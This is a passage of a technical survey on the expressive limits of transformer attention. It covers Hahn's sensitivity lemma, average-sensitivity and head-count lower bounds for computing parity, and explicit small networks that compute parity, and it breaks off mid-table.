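Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models*, showed that soft attention with fixed-precision numbers, strict masks and no positional encodings defines the same class of languages as hard attention with leftmost tie-breaking. Jerad and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer the leftmost rule when using hard attention as a simplified model of real transformers. They suggest that it may also explain why trained transformers struggle in experiments with flip-flop, a task in which the model must recall the symbol that followed the most recent "write" instruction. The leftmost rule can't find the most recent instance of something,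 which this task requires.

The explanation is plausible, but the equivalence holds only without positional encodings, which real models use. Some positional schemes favour recent symbols, and Jerad and colleagues think these schemes may work well partly because they approximate the rightmost rule.

Averaging over ties makes hard attention more powerful when precision is unlimited, because a head can then measure proportions. At fixed precision, averaging is only as powerful as choosing the leftmost tied position, and choosing the rightmost is more powerful than both.

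## Why soft attention loses track of single symbols

A hard attention head can find a single 0 among a million ones, and its output then depends on that 0 alone. A soft attention head has to average, so the 0 shares the output with every other position, and its share shrinks as the string grows. Hahn proved a precise version of this, which later papers cite as Hahn's Lemma 5:

For any fixed transformer with soft attention, there is a constant $K$ such that, for every input length $n$, changing any one symbol except the last changes the final activation $y_n^{(L)}$ by at most $K/n$.

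The constant depends on the network's weights but not on $n$. The network computes its answer from $y_n^{(L)}$ alone, so if changing one symbol changes the answer, the network must detect that change from a difference that is tiny on long strings. This is always the case in parity, where flipping any symbol changes the answer.

### One changed symbol, layer by layer

The proof compares the network's activations on two strings that differ only at position $i$. It starts with a cap on the attention weights. The alphabet is finite, and the learned weights and positional encodings are bounded, so no activation vector can be longer than some constant $F$. A score is a dot product of two vectors computed from activations, so it can't exceed a constant times $F^2$. Call this limit $A$. All scores then lie between $-A$ and $A$, and a position gets the most weight when its own score is $A$ and all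 the others are $-A$:

$$w_{ij} \le \frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + (n-1)e^{-A}} \le \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}$$

For example, if the scores stay between −1 and 1, no position among 1,001 can have a weight above 0.0074, about seven times its weight under uniform attention.

Let $D$ be the distance between the embeddings of the old symbol and the new one. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at position $i$, by $D$. In the first layer, a head at any other position gives position $i$ a weight of at most $e^{2A}/(n-1)$, so its output changes by an amount of order $1/n$. Position $i$ itself keeps a difference of constant size, because the skip connection passes its own vector on to the next layer.

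From the second layer on, a head at another position averages over one vector with a change of constant size and $n-1$ vectors with changes of order $1/n$. The large change again arrives multiplied by at most $e^{2A}/(n-1)$. The small ones together contribute no more than order $1/n$, because an average can't exceed its largest term. The feed-forward network then multiplies the difference by at most its Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. With $C = 2(1 + e^{2A} + \Lambda)$, Hahn's bounds on the differences after layer $k$ are

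$$\|\Delta y_i^{(k)}\| \le C^{2k} D, \qquad \|\Delta y_j^{(k)}\| \le \frac{H^k C^{2k} D}{n} \quad (j \ne i)$$

Setting $k = L$ and $j = n$ gives the lemma.

Hahn's written proof omits the changed symbol's effect on the attention scores, and through them on the weights. At a position other than $i$, the score for position $i$ may change by a constant amount, but the weight on position $i$ is of order $1/n$ both before and after. The other scores change by order $1/n$, which shifts the weights by a total of order $1/n$. So $K$ has to be larger than Hahn's formula gives, but the rate is the same.

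$K$ can be very large. With two layers, one head, $\Lambda = 1$ and $A = 1$, $C^4$ is about 124,000, so the bound falls below $D$ only for strings of more than 124,000 symbols. Larger scores make the bound much weaker. With $A = 5$, the cap on a single attention weight stays above 1, and so rules out nothing, until the string has about 22,000 symbols. Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025), in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, had the same problem when they measured how quickly attention over $n$ tokens approaches its limit for infinitely many tokens. Their error bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, but its constant grows exponentially with the radius of the region they consider, and they acknowledge that the bound loses practical value when the radius is large.

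Hahn notes that the argument also works for other fixed-depth architectures that combine their inputs smoothly, such as convolutional networks with average pooling.

### From a small difference to a probability

A single head with uniform attention dilutes a symbol even in short inputs, because no large constants are involved. Over $n$ bits it returns $c/n$, where $c$ is the number of ones. Suppose the rest of the network, the read-out, has a Lipschitz constant of 5 and turns $c/n$ into a logit $s$, which the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts into a probability. Flipping one bit changes $c/n$ by $1/n$, so it changes the logit by at most $5/n$.

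| Length | Largest change in the logit from one flip | Where a probability of 0.5 can move to | Lowest average cross-entropy on the two strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.576 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.681 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.692 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005 | 0.500001 | 0.693 |

The last column assumes that the two strings have different parity and that the read-out is optimal, placing the two logits equally far on either side of zero. At 1,000 bits, the read-out's cross-entropy is already within about 0.001 of a coin flip's.

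Two random strings usually differ by much more than one flip. For 1,000 random bits, the standard deviation of $c/n$ is about 0.016, or sixteen flips. This spread helps with majority, where most random strings are many flips from the boundary between yes and no, but not with parity, where every string is one flip from the boundary. The spread also shrinks with length. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) proves that if the tokens are independent draws from a finite vocabulary, the variance of an attention head's output tends to zero as the sequence grows.

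### Predicting the next symbol

Hahn applies the lemma to language modelling in Theorem 6. As $n$ grows, a soft attention transformer's cross-entropy on the next symbol converges to chance level for parity. For Dyck-2, it stays at least a fixed amount above the best possible value.

The parity strings come from the random source described earlier, which stops with probability $p$ whenever the number of ones so far is even, and otherwise emits a random bit. Suppose the model predicts at a marker placed after the prefix, so that the lemma covers every bit. Flipping the last bit of any prefix gives another prefix that the source is equally likely to produce, and exactly one of the two has an even number of ones. By the lemma, the model's activations on the two differ by at most $K/n$, so on long prefixes its predictions are almost the same for both.

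With $p = 0.1$, an ideal predictor gives the end of the string a probability of 0.1 after an even prefix and 0 after an odd one. On very long prefixes, a transformer can do no better than assign 0.05 after both. Hahn calls the resulting score the unigram chance level, meaning the score of a model that ignores the prefix and uses only the frequency of each symbol. This is a cross-entropy of 0.857 nats per prediction, compared with 0.821 for the ideal predictor.

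That gap is small because each symbol from the source carries little information about parity. The theorem also concerns prefixes of a given length, and this source rarely produces long ones. With $p = 0.1$, about five strings in $10^{23}$ reach 1,000 symbols. A transformer could therefore score very well on average across the source and still be at chance on long prefixes.

For Dyck-2, Hahn took the distribution from an earlier experimental study. A grammar starts with the symbol $S$ and rewrites each $S$ as $(S)S$ or $[S]S$, with probability $p/2$ each, or deletes it with probability $1-p$. Consider the prefix "([]". The next symbol is a closing bracket with probability $1-p$, and it must then be ")". If we change the first symbol to "[", the closing bracket must be "]". On long prefixes of this kind, the lemma again implies that the model's predictions are almost the same for both versions.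 Since the two versions are equally likely, the model can only guess the type of the closing bracket, and its average loss on that choice is at least $\log 2$ (about 0.693). An ideal predictor would have zero loss on it.

The argument needs a prefix that ends with a closing bracket, because the lemma doesn't cover changes to the last symbol, and that still has an open bracket. Let $P_0$ be a lower bound on the probability that a long prefix meets both conditions. Hahn showed that $P_0$ can be a positive number that doesn't depend on $n$. The excess cross-entropy is then at least

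$$P_0 \,(1-p)\, \log 2$$

With $p = 0.4$, the calculated probability for long prefixes is about 0.53 at even lengths and 0.58 at odd ones, so the excess is at least 0.22 per prediction. This lower bound does not correspond to chance-level prediction, since the model may still predict well whether the next bracket opens or closes.

### Confidence and accuracy

Neither the lemma nor the theorem limits accuracy. In the example with 1,000 bits, a read-out that gives the two strings logits of 0.0025 and −0.0025 classifies both correctly. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a small transformer that classifies parity correctly in this way at every length. It made no mistakes on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its cross-entropy rose towards that of a coin flip, as the lemma implies.

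The missing confidence does not matter if a program just takes the likelier label, provided that the arithmetic is precise enough to preserve a tiny margin, but it does matter if one samples strings from the model. After a long prefix with an odd number of ones, the best possible transformer for the source with $p = 0.1$ would stop about one time in twenty, when it should never stop. Chiang and Cholak think that achievable cross-entropy is probably not a very useful measure of what an architecture can express, because it can depend on small details of the model.

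Hahn would have preferred a limit on accuracy, as for hard attention, but proving one for Boolean formulas would separate NC1 from a subclass of TC0. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), there is still no explicit lower bound against TC0 circuits of more than a small constant depth. Anthropic's November 2026 proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, doesn't help either. Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

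### What the lemma assumes

Lemma 5 requires fixed numbers of layers and heads, bounded weights and positional encodings, softmax attention over the whole input, and a feed-forward network with a finite Lipschitz constant. It also excludes any normalisation step that can magnify small differences without limit. Dropping any one of these conditions either removes the bound or changes its rate.

The bound grows with the number of layers $L$ because it contains the factor $C^{2L}$, where $C$ is at least 4. With $\log_2 n$ layers, this factor is at least $n^4$, so dividing by $n$ no longer makes the bound small. A network of that depth can compute parity by combining the bits in pairs.

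A single uniform head returns $c/n$. If a layer has $n$ such heads and adds their outputs, the sum is $c$, so flipping one symbol changes the sum by 1 at any sequence length.

**Size of the weights.** One matrix entry that grows in proportion to $n$ has the same effect as the $n$ heads, since it turns $c/n$ back into $c$. Large attention scores instead let a head concentrate on a few positions. The lead in score that one token needs to keep half of the attention grows only logarithmically with $n$. By the formula in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), it is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. These leads are small enough that a fixed network with large enough scores can keep track of one symbol at any length used in practice, though not at every length.

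Trained networks don't necessarily find scores that large. Chiang and Cholak trained small transformers on FIRST, the language of bit strings that begin with a 1. The task requires no counting, but the lemma applies because one symbol decides the answer. They trained on strings of length 10, 30, 100 or 300 and tested on strings of length 1,000. None of the networks was perfectly accurate, and those trained at length 10 did barely better than guessing.

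A simplified version of the explanation treats attention as a weighted vote on whether the first symbol is a 1. Each 1 in the string is a vote for yes and each 0 is a vote for no. The first vote counts $e^c$ times, where $c$ is the score of the first position and all the others score 0. If $e^c = 10$, the first vote always outweighs the other nine on a string of 10 bits. On 1,000 random bits, the other votes typically differ from an even split by about 16. The first vote can offset a deviation of only 5, so the network identifies the first symbol correctly about 62 per cent of the time.

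Multiplying all scores by $\ln n$ solves the problem, because the first vote then counts $n^c$ times. With this change, the networks learned FIRST perfectly from every training length. The change also modestly improved English-to-Vietnamese translation when Chiang and Cholak trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, raising the score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4. It made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had similar lengths.

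*Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) shows that any rule for turning scores into weights has a limited capacity to pick out tokens if it ignores sequence length. Replacing softmax with another rule therefore isn't enough by itself.

Parity depends on every position, so concentrating on one doesn't directly help compute it, but large scores can still help in a later layer, as Hahn and Rofin explain in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024). Suppose the activation at one position is close to the parity (written as +1 or −1) divided by $n$, and the activation at another is close to the negative of that value. An extra layer can multiply these activations by $n^2$ when it computes its scores. The two scores then differ by order $n$, so the head attends almost entirely to one position or the other, depending on the parity, and can return a value very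 close to the exact answer. With a fixed multiplier, the scores would differ only by order $1/n$, and the head would barely distinguish the positions.

Positional encodings that grow with the position make $F$, and therefore $A$, grow. Once the scores can reach about half of $\ln n$, the factor $e^{2A}$ cancels the division by $n$. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) gives a four-layer soft attention network that computes parity with encodings that grow no faster than a polynomial.

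A ReLU feed-forward network with fixed weights has a finite Lipschitz constant. A step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, could instead turn an arbitrarily small difference in the activations into a difference of 1.

Layer normalisation can restore the confidence that attention has reduced, because rescaling a vector to unit variance turns $(s, -s)$ into $(1, -1)$ for any positive $s$, however small. Chiang and Cholak point out that real implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which limits the magnification, so the lemma holds again.

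**Attention over the whole input.** Hahn's heads average over all $n$ positions, while a head with a causal mask at position $j$ averages over only the first $j$. The first symbol therefore has a large share of the average at early positions, and later layers read those positions. With uniform attention, the share after one layer is $1/j$. The second layer averages these shares, which at position $n$ gives

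$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right) \approx \frac{\ln n}{n}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, this is about 0.0075, compared with 0.001 for a network without a mask. Each further layer multiplies the rate by $\ln n$, so $L$ layers give a rate of $(\ln n)^{L-1}/n$, up to a constant. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) uses uniform causal attention in every layer to show that its upper bound on sensitivity is tight up to a constant factor. The influence of a single symbol still tends to zero under a mask, but much more slowly in a deep network.

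## How many heads a single layer needs for parity

In 2026, theorists proved stronger limits for networks with a single attention layer. Unlike Hahn's lemma, these limits apply to accuracy, and they hold for weights of any size and for infinitely precise arithmetic.

A single layer is easier to analyse because no earlier layer has mixed the symbols, so each vector that the last position averages depends only on one symbol and its position. A causal mask makes no difference, because the last position attends to the whole string with or without one.

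### A limit on average sensitivity

The *average sensitivity* of a function on bit strings is the number of single-bit flips that change its output, averaged over all strings of length $n$. Parity has the highest possible value, $n$, because every flip changes the answer. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga proved that any fixed one-layer transformer with soft attention computes a function whose average sensitivity is at most

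$$\sqrt{n}\,(\log n)^{O(1)}$$

The exponent of the logarithm doesn't depend on $n$. The theorem allows any number of heads, a feed-forward network after the attention, and positional encodings that depend on $n$ in any way. For long enough strings the bound is below $n$, so no such transformer computes parity at every length.

The bound also limits how often the network can compute parity correctly. Flipping a random bit of a random string always changes its parity. If the output stays the same, the network is right on exactly one of the two strings. If the output changes, the network is right on both or neither. A function with average sensitivity $s$ therefore agrees with parity on at most a fraction $\frac12 + \frac{s}{2n}$ of all strings. For a fixed one-layer transformer, this fraction tends to one half as $n$ grows.

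Majority shows that the bound is nearly tight. For odd $n$, one head can decide majority by comparing $c/n$, the fraction of ones, with 1/2. Flipping one bit can change the majority only if the numbers of ones and zeros differ by one. About 16 per cent of 101-bit strings meet this condition, and each has 51 bits whose flip changes the majority, so the average sensitivity is about 8, compared with 101 for parity. In general, majority's average sensitivity is about $0.8\sqrt n$. Majority also agrees with parity as often as this sensitivity permits. Answering "odd" when a 101-bit string has more ones than zeros, and "even" otherwise, is right 54 per cent of the time.

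### From attention to polynomials

The proof turns the network into a small set of polynomials. Begin by fixing the last bit, say to 0, which fixes the query at the last position. The unnormalised weight of any other position $i$ is then one of two positive numbers, $\rho_i^0$ if its bit is 0 and $\rho_i^1$ if its bit is 1. Both cases fit one linear formula, $\rho_i^0 + (\rho_i^1 - \rho_i^0)x_i$. The same is true of the weight multiplied by the value vector, so every coordinate of a head's output is a ratio of linear polynomials in the bits:

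$$\frac{a_0 + a_1x_1 + \dots + a_{n-1}x_{n-1}}{b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{n-1}x_{n-1}}$$

The exponentials in the softmax affect only the coefficients. This is why large scores, which defeat Hahn's lemma, don't matter here.

The rest of the network does a fixed calculation on a fixed number of these ratios. We can write this calculation as a logical formula about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. For instance, $t = p/q$ becomes $t \cdot q = p$, and $y = \max(0, x)$ becomes "either $x < 0$ and $y = 0$, or $x \ge 0$ and $y = x$". The formula introduces intermediate results with phrases of the form "there is a number $t$ such that".

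Alfred Tarski and Abraham Seidenberg showed that such phrases can always be removed. For example, "there is a number $t$ with $t^2 + bt + c < 0$" means the same as $b^2 - 4c > 0$. After this step, called *quantifier elimination*, the network's answer depends only on the signs of $K$ polynomials in the $x_i$, each of degree at most $D$. The coefficients change with $n$, but $K$ and $D$ don't, because the formula is the same for every length.

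Flipping an input bit can change the answer only if it changes one of these signs. The remaining step is to bound how often such a flip changes the sign of a low-degree polynomial.

The proof works with any form of positional encoding. It would also work with layer normalisation after the attention, even without the small constant in the denominator, because the same logic can easily express a square root ($y = \sqrt{x}$ means $y \ge 0$ and $y^2 = x$).

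### How often a polynomial changes sign

A *polynomial threshold function* of degree $d$ outputs 1 or 0 according to the sign of a degree-$d$ polynomial in the bits. Majority is an example with $d = 1$. Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial conjectured in 1994 that such a function has the highest average sensitivity when its polynomial changes sign between the middle levels of the cube of bit strings, where the number of ones is close to $n/2$. This would make the maximum about $d\sqrt n$. Kane (2012), in *The Correct Exponent for the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture*, came close to that with the bound

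$$\sqrt{n}\,(\log n)^{O(d \log d)}\, 2^{O(d^2 \log d)}$$

Kane's proof divides the variables into $b$ blocks and, for each block, sets the variables outside it at random. For most blocks, the mean of the resulting polynomial is much larger than its standard deviation, so its sign almost never changes as the block's variables vary. On average, the sign still depends noticeably on only about $\sqrt b$ blocks, up to lower-order factors. Repeating the argument inside those blocks gives $\sqrt n$ in total, with logarithmic factors from small losses at each repetition.

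Applying this bound to the $K$ polynomials of a one-layer transformer gives the theorem. Because the answer may depend on whether a polynomial is exactly zero, the proof replaces each polynomial with two that are never zero on bit strings, one with a tiny number added and the other with it subtracted.

The logarithms are no longer necessary. Chang, Slote and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimates for the Boolean Surface Area of Polynomial Threshold Functions* that OpenAI proved in September 2026 that the average sensitivity of a degree-$d$ polynomial threshold function is at most $8d\sqrt n$. An earlier counterexample had ruled out Gotsman and Linial's exact formula, but not this growth rate. The average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer is therefore at most $16KD\sqrt n$. Majority attains this rate, so only the constant can still be improved. However, quantifier elimination can make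 $K$ and $D$ very large.

A related result applies to a head's output before any threshold. Grebennikov (2026), in *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem*, gives a proof, discovered by GPT-6 Pro, that covers ratios of two degree-$d$ polynomials when the ratio stays between $-M$ and $M$. The mean squared change from flipping a bit, summed over all $n$ positions, is at most about $10\,d\sqrt n\,M^2$. For a single head, $d$ is 1 once the last bit is fixed. On a million random bits, flipping a random bit changes the head's output by at most about $0.1M$ (in root mean square), however large its attention scores are. Hahn's lemma gives a much faster decay, $1/n$, but only for bounded scores.

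Earlier methods for proving limits on one-layer transformers can't be used to show that parity is hard. One method, from communication complexity, divides the input bits between two people, Alice and Bob, who each add up the attention terms for their own bits and exchange the totals. If they need long messages to compute a function, a transformer needs many heads, wide vectors or high precision to compute it. But for parity, Alice only has to send one bit, the parity of her share.

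Another method treats Bob's bits as selecting a function of Alice's bits, and measures the variety of these functions by their VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions can produce every combination of answers. For parity, Bob's bits select either the parity of Alice's bits or its opposite. Because there are only two functions, the VC dimension is 1 however the bits are divided. Average sensitivity works for parity because it measures how often flipping one input bit changes the answer, and it doesn't require dividing the input.

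### Heads multiplied by the complexity of the read-out

The theorem on average sensitivity doesn't give the length at which a particular network fails, or how much an extra head helps. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, answers both questions for networks that apply a rational function to the sum of the head outputs. A rational function of degree $p$ is a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most $p$. If a layer with $h$ heads and such a read-out computes parity on $n$ bits, then

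$$hp \ge \frac{n}{4}$$

The width of the vectors doesn't appear in the bound, so wider vectors can't replace heads.

The proof bounds the degrees of polynomials. Without fixing the last bit, each head is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most 2, because a position's weight depends on its own bit and on the last one. Putting $h$ heads over a common denominator gives degree at most $2h$, and applying the read-out gives a numerator and denominator both of degree at most $2hp$. Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved in 1994 that if the sign of a ratio of polynomials gives the parity of $n$ bits, the degrees of the numerator and denominator add up to at least $n$. So $4hp \ge n$. Fixing the last bit would halve the degrees and improve the bound to $hp \ge (n-1)/2$.

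The dependence on $p$ is real, as two bits already show. A single head with equal weights returns $z = c/2$, which is 0, 1/2 or 1. The read-out

$$\frac{z - 0.25}{z - 0.75}$$

gives 1/3, −1 and 3, so it is positive when the number of ones is even and negative when it is odd. The ratio changes sign once where its numerator is zero and once where its denominator is zero. A ratio of degree $p$ can change sign up to $2p$ times in this way, so one head with a read-out of degree about $n/2$ computes parity on $n$ bits.

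Hsu also bounds accuracy. The sign of a ratio $P/Q$ is the same as the sign of the product $PQ$, which here has degree at most $4hp$. Assuming the Gotsman–Linial conjecture, Hsu limited the correlation with parity (twice the accuracy minus one) to order $\sqrt{hp}/n^{1/4}$. OpenAI's proof removes the assumption, and the flipping argument above gives a smaller limit, so that accuracy on random strings is at most

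$$\frac12 + \frac{16\,hp}{\sqrt n}$$

With eight heads and $p = 1$, this upper bound on accuracy falls below 100 per cent only for strings longer than about 65,000 bits. Perfect accuracy is already impossible beyond 32 bits, because it requires $hp \ge n/4$.

Real read-outs are ReLU networks, not rational functions. Matus Telgarsky had shown in 2017 that rational functions of moderate degree approximate ReLU networks closely, and GPT-5.5 used this to derive a ReLU version for Hsu's paper. Suppose the read-out has depth $\ell$ and at most $m$ gates per layer, and the absolute values of each gate's input weights and bias add up to at most 1. Suppose also that the head outputs add up to a vector with all its entries between −1 and 1. If the network computes parity with margin $\gamma$, meaning that its score is always at least $\gamma$ away from the threshold, then for some universal constant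 $C$

$$h\,m^{\ell}\left(\ln \frac{2\ell}{\gamma}\right)^{2\ell} \ge \frac{n}{C}$$

The margin matters because the rational function only approximates the network. An error of $\gamma/2$ leaves all the signs correct, but a smaller $\gamma$ requires a higher degree. For fixed depth and a margin that shrinks no faster than an inverse power of $n$, the product $hm^\ell$ must be at least $n$ divided by a power of $\log n$.

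The ReLU bound alone doesn't rule out a fixed network with tiny margins. With $h$, $m$ and $\ell$ fixed, the inequality only requires the margin to shrink roughly like $e^{-n^{1/(2\ell)}}$, up to a constant in the exponent. The average sensitivity theorem has no condition on the margin, and it excludes these networks too once $n$ is large enough.

### Exactly k heads for k bits

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, proved that a single layer with $k$ heads and no feed-forward network can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k+1$ bits, for vectors of any width and numbers of any precision.

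Their input is a string of bits followed by a question mark, where the network computes a score for "even" and a score for "odd". Only the difference matters, and each head contributes separately to it. At the question mark, head $j$ gives position $i$ a positive weight $r_{j,i}(x_i)$ before normalisation, and the value there adds $u_{j,i}(x_i)$ to the difference. The question mark's own weight $r_{j,?}$ and value $u_{j,?}$ are constants. So the difference is

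$$\Delta(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{s_j(x)}{d_j(x)}, \qquad d_j(x) = r_{j,?} + \sum_i r_{j,i}(x_i), \qquad s_j(x) = r_{j,?}u_{j,?} + \sum_i r_{j,i}(x_i)\,u_{j,i}(x_i)$$

The network answers "odd" if $\Delta(x) < 0$ and "even" otherwise.

Suppose that $k$ heads compute the parity of $k+1$ bits. Let $\sigma(x)$ be $+1$ if $x$ has an even number of ones and $-1$ if it has an odd number. Then $\sigma(x)\Delta(x)$ is at least zero for every string, and greater than zero for every string with an odd number of ones.

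Now multiply $\Delta(x)$ by all the denominators. They are positive, so the result has the same sign:

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j(x) \prod_{l \ne j} d_l(x)$$

Expanding the brackets turns $F$ into a sum of products, each with $k$ factors, one from each head. Every factor is either a constant or depends on a single bit, so each product depends on at most $k$ of the $k+1$ bits.

Pair up the strings that differ only in that missing bit. The product has the same value on both strings of a pair, while $\sigma$ has opposite signs, so the two cancel. Adding up $\sigma(x)$ times the product over all $2^{k+1}$ strings therefore gives zero. Since this holds for every product in $F$,

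$$\sum_{x} \sigma(x) F(x) = 0$$

But if the network computes parity, no term in this sum is negative, and the $2^k$ terms for odd strings are positive, so the sum is greater than zero. This contradiction proves the result.

With one head and two bits, the identity gives $F(00) - F(01) - F(10) + F(11) = 0$. Parity would need $F(00)$ and $F(11)$ to be at least zero and $F(01)$ and $F(10)$ to be negative, which would make the left side positive. This is also the usual proof that a linear threshold can't compute "exclusive or".

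The proof uses only the fact that each term depends on one bit, so it holds however the network represents that bit. Adding a constant to the score doesn't help, because multiplying by the denominators turns the constant into another sum of products with $k$ factors, and these cancel in the same way.

The same argument covers other tasks, such as endpoint selection. The input is $k$ bits followed by two different symbols, and the network must output the first symbol if the bits have even parity and the second otherwise. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that this takes exactly $k+1$ heads. Even when a single bit determines which symbol to output, one head can't do the task at any width, but two heads can.

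### Two heads for two bits

To compute $k$-bit parity with $k$ heads, Rajaraman and colleagues choose the weights so that head $j$ has the denominator $c + j$, where $c$ is again the number of ones. The numerators can be any linear functions of $c$, and the question mark's own weight is small enough to ignore. Sums of fractions of this form can produce

$$\Delta(c) = \frac{(-1)^k\,(c - \tfrac12)(c - \tfrac32)\cdots(c - k + \tfrac12)}{(c+1)(c+2)\cdots(c+k)}$$

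The numerator is zero halfway between each pair of consecutive integers from 0 to $k$, so its sign alternates as $c$ increases. It is positive at $c = 0$, as required for an even count.

For $k = 2$, splitting this expression into partial fractions, with the constant part in the first head, gives

$$\Delta(c) = \frac{4.75 + c}{c+1} - \frac{8.75}{c+2}$$

In the first head, a 1 has weight 1.5 and a 0 has weight 0.5, so the weights add up to $c + 1$. The values are 2.25 for a 1 and 4.75 for a 0. In the second head, a 1 has weight 2 and a 0 has weight 1, so the weights add up to $c + 2$. The values are −2.1875 for a 1 and −4.375 for a 0.

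| Input | Number of ones | First head | Second head | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 4.75 | −4.375 | +0.375 | even |
| 01 or 10 | 1 | 2.875 | −2.917 | −0.042 | odd |
| 11 | 2 | 2.25 | −2.1875 | +0.0625 | even |

Each head computes a weighted average that moves in only one direction as the number of ones grows. The sum of the two averages changes direction because they move at different rates.

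At $c = 1$ the two outputs differ by less than 1.5 per cent of their size, so an error of 1.5 per cent in either could give the wrong answer. The margin shrinks quickly as $k$ grows. For ten bits, the formula gives 0.18 for the string of all zeros but only about $-0.00000003$ for strings with seven ones. For those strings, the largest contribution from a single head is about 760,000, so the heads' outputs must cancel to about 13 significant digits. Single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven, so rounding would destroy the answer.

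Other weights might give larger margins. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that every function $k$ heads can compute can also be computed with finite precision, but their bound on the number of bits per weight grows exponentially with the number of heads times the length of the string. The bound on width is much smaller. Vectors with $2k+1$ entries are always enough for a yes-or-no task, because the answer depends on the vectors only through their products with $k$ queries and $k$ read-out directions.

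Parity needs only $n$ heads, far fewer than most functions of $n$ bits. Rajaraman and colleagues show that $2^n$ heads are enough to compute any such function. Each head detects whether all the bits in one particular set are 1, and the read-out adds up these results with suitable coefficients. A counting argument shows that almost all functions need at least a constant times $2^n/n^2$ heads. The answers of a $k$-head layer on all inputs are the signs of $2^n$ polynomials in about $4kn$ parameters, so such layers can compute at most $2^{O(kn^2)}$ of the $2^{2^n}$ possible functions. No one has yet found an explicit, natural function that needs exponentially many heads.

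### Replacing heads with a feed-forward network

The alternating-sum proof depends on adding the head outputs without any further processing. A feed-forward network can instead square a head's output, which makes the numerator a product of two sums whose terms can involve two different bits. Similarly, a read-out of degree $p$ can get terms with $p$ bits from a single head. This is why Hsu's bound contains the product $hp$, and why one head is enough if the feed-forward network can grow.

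With ReLU gates, the simplest construction uses one head that returns $z = c/n$, followed by one hidden layer that computes the zigzag

$$g(z) = 1 - 2nz + 4n \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (-1)^{i+1} \max\!\left(0,\, z - \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

This equals $+1$ when $c$ is even and $-1$ when $c$ is odd. Each gate adds one corner to the zigzag, so the network needs about one gate per input bit, or roughly 1,000 for 1,024 bits.

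A deeper feed-forward network needs far fewer gates, because it can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half repeatedly. One fold takes two gates:

$$T(z) = \max(0, 2z) - \max(0, 4z - 2)$$

The map $T$ doubles $z$ up to $z = 1/2$ and then falls back to 0 at $z = 1$. If $c$ of the $n$ bits are ones and $n$ is a power of two, applying $T$ to $c/n$ gives a fraction with half the denominator and a numerator of the same parity. After $\log_2 n$ applications, the result is 1 if $c$ is odd and 0 if it is even. With five ones among eight bits, the values are 5/8, 3/4, 1/2 and 1. For 1,024 bits, ten applications with two gates each are enough. The factor $m^\ell$ in Hsu's ReLU bound reflects the same effect, since depth multiplies the number of corners while width only adds to it.

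The number of heads a single layer needs for parity therefore depends on the read-out. Without a feed-forward network, the layer needs one head per bit, but with enough gates or enough depth after the attention, it needs only one head. If the heads and the read-out both stay the same size as the input grows, the layer fails at some length, whatever the positional encoding. Two attention layers are enough to avoid this, as Chiang and Cholak's parity transformer shows, so two is the minimum.

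## Small fixed transformers that compute parity exactly

With one attention layer, the read-out has to produce the alternation between odd and even, and a fixed read-out can alternate only a fixed number of times. A network with a second layer can get the alternation from its positional encodings. If the encoding of position $i$ includes $(-1)^i$, the encodings alternate along a string of any length, and the network can find the parity of $c$ ones by attending to position $c$ and reading the sign there.

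In most known constructions, an early layer averages over the string, which turns the number of 1s, $c$, into a value such as $c/n$. A later layer gives position $c$ the highest attention score and reads that position's sign. The numbers of layers and heads do not grow with $n$. Selecting position $c$ is difficult because one extra 1 changes the average by only about $1/n$, and a soft attention head has to use that small difference to pick out one position among $n$.

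### Chiang and Cholak's network on a five-bit string

Chiang and Cholak put a marker at position 0, before the bits, and read the answer there. The initial vector at position $i$ has three entries that identify the symbol, plus $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$, where $n$ is the length including the marker. For example, the string 10110 has three ones and gives $n = 6$.

In the first attention layer, all the scores are zero, so every position receives the plain average over the six tokens. One entry of this average is the fraction of ones, $c/n = 3/6$.

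The feed-forward network at position $i$ then compares $c/n$ with $i/n$, using three ReLU gates:

$$\max\left(0, \frac{c-i-1}{n}\right) - 2\max\left(0, \frac{c-i}{n}\right) + \max\left(0, \frac{c-i+1}{n}\right)$$

At position 3 this is $0 - 0 + 1/6 = 1/6$. At position 2 it is $0 - 2/6 + 2/6 = 0$, and it is zero at every other position too. In general, the result is $1/n$ at position $c$ and zero elsewhere. Three gates are enough for any length because each position needs only one comparison.

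In the second layer, the marker attends with two heads. The first head gives odd positions a score of 1 and even positions a score of −1, and the second does the reverse. Each head takes a weighted average of the flags, and the layer subtracts the second head's average from the first's.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
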